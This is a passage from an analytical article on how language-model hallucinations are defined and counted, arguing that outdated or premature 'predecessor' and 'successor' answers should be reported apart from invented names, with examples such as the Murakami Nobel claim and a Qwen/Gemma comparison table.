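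A definition based on sources is also hard to apply because most developers do not publish their training data. Bang and colleagues drew test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models had trained on it. A model has therefore probably seen the right answer, but this does not show whether another page in the training data supported the wrong one.

### "Temporal disorientation"

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes a category called "temporal disorientation" for outdated, anachronistic and otherwise temporally incorrect facts. Its example is a model's claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016, though Cossio notes that Murakami had not won the prize at all.

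The claim that Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature is false, but it is not temporally shifted. Bob Dylan won that year. Naming Svetlana Alexievich, who won in 2015, would have been a predecessor error, and naming Kazuo Ishiguro, who won in 2017, would have been a successor error. Murakami is not on the list of winners, so the answer would have been wrong for any year.

The example comes from Li, Song and colleagues (2025), who aptly use it to illustrate "fact-conflicting hallucination", their term for content that contradicts established facts. Liu, Gangal and colleagues use almost the same example, with Murakami as the 2023 winner instead of Jon Fosse, and also present it as just a false claim. Cossio's taxonomy wrongly classifies an error as temporal because the sentence contains a year.

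A correct classification can change when a new winner is added to the timeline. Suppose a model had named the South Korean novelist Han Kang as the winner of the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. Before October 2024, her name would have been unmatched because she had not won the prize. She won it that month, so the same answer would now count as a successor error, although neither the model nor the reason for its answer had changed.

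Cossio also reports that temporal disorientation accounts for 12% of identified hallucination cases. Cossio does not describe the models or questions behind this figure, and cites Li and colleagues and a survey of hallucinations in code generation. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often models name a predecessor or successor.

### Effects on counts and comparisons

The choice of definition can reverse a comparison between models. Three of the models that Elbadry and colleagues tested share a June 2024 cutoff, so the same facts had drifted for all three. The table regroups these models' wrong answers about those facts.

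| Model | Former holders | Unmatched names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37 | 226 | 263 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 127 | 135 | 262 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70 | 187 | 257 |

If every false answer is a hallucination, the three models are almost equal, with Gemma-2-2B slightly ahead. If naming a former holder doesn't count, Gemma-2-9B has the fewest hallucinations and Qwen-2.5-7B has 67% more.

Counting only fabrication as hallucination can reduce the total much further. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) classifies errors in Arabic answers from one model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct. Of the passages marked as hallucinated, 58.9% contradicted a fact, 27.4% were inconsistent with the context and 11.1% contained fabricated facts. The contradictions include errors unrelated to dates, so these figures do not show how much of the reduction would come from excluding temporally shifted answers.

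The definition also affects claims of improvement. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 50 naming former holders and 50 giving invented names, and a search tool corrects 40 of the outdated answers but none of the invented ones. The developer could report 40% fewer hallucinations if all false answers count, but no reduction if only inventions do. A model that learned to decline instead of inventing names could produce far fewer inventions but just as many outdated answers.

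Sorting hallucinations into subcategories can also hide some temporally shifted answers. "Outdatedness hallucination" covers answers that were once correct but no longer are, such as a predecessor named as the current holder. It doesn't cover a successor named too early, such as May for 2011. In *A Survey of Large Language Models*, that error could fall under wrong names or wrong chronological connections. Counting only outdated answers would therefore miss successor errors.

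Tests also differ in what they count as one error. "Tom Wolf, a Democrat, is the governor of Pennsylvania" contains two claims, and for 2024 only the claim about his office is false. Ravichander and colleagues score the share of unsupported facts in an answer, so this answer would score 50%. Liu, Gangal and colleagues define hallucination so that the whole answer counts as one because it contains a false claim.

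Definitions of hallucination also differ in how they treat expressions of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. If one test counts "I don't know" as a hallucination and another doesn't, a cautious model will score worse on the first.

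Researchers who disagree about what counts as a hallucination can still make their results comparable by reporting predecessors, successors, unmatched names and expressions of uncertainty separately. Readers could then count temporally shifted answers as hallucinations or leave them out. Kim and colleagues' categories do not allow this, because their "confabulation" can cover both outdated and invented names.
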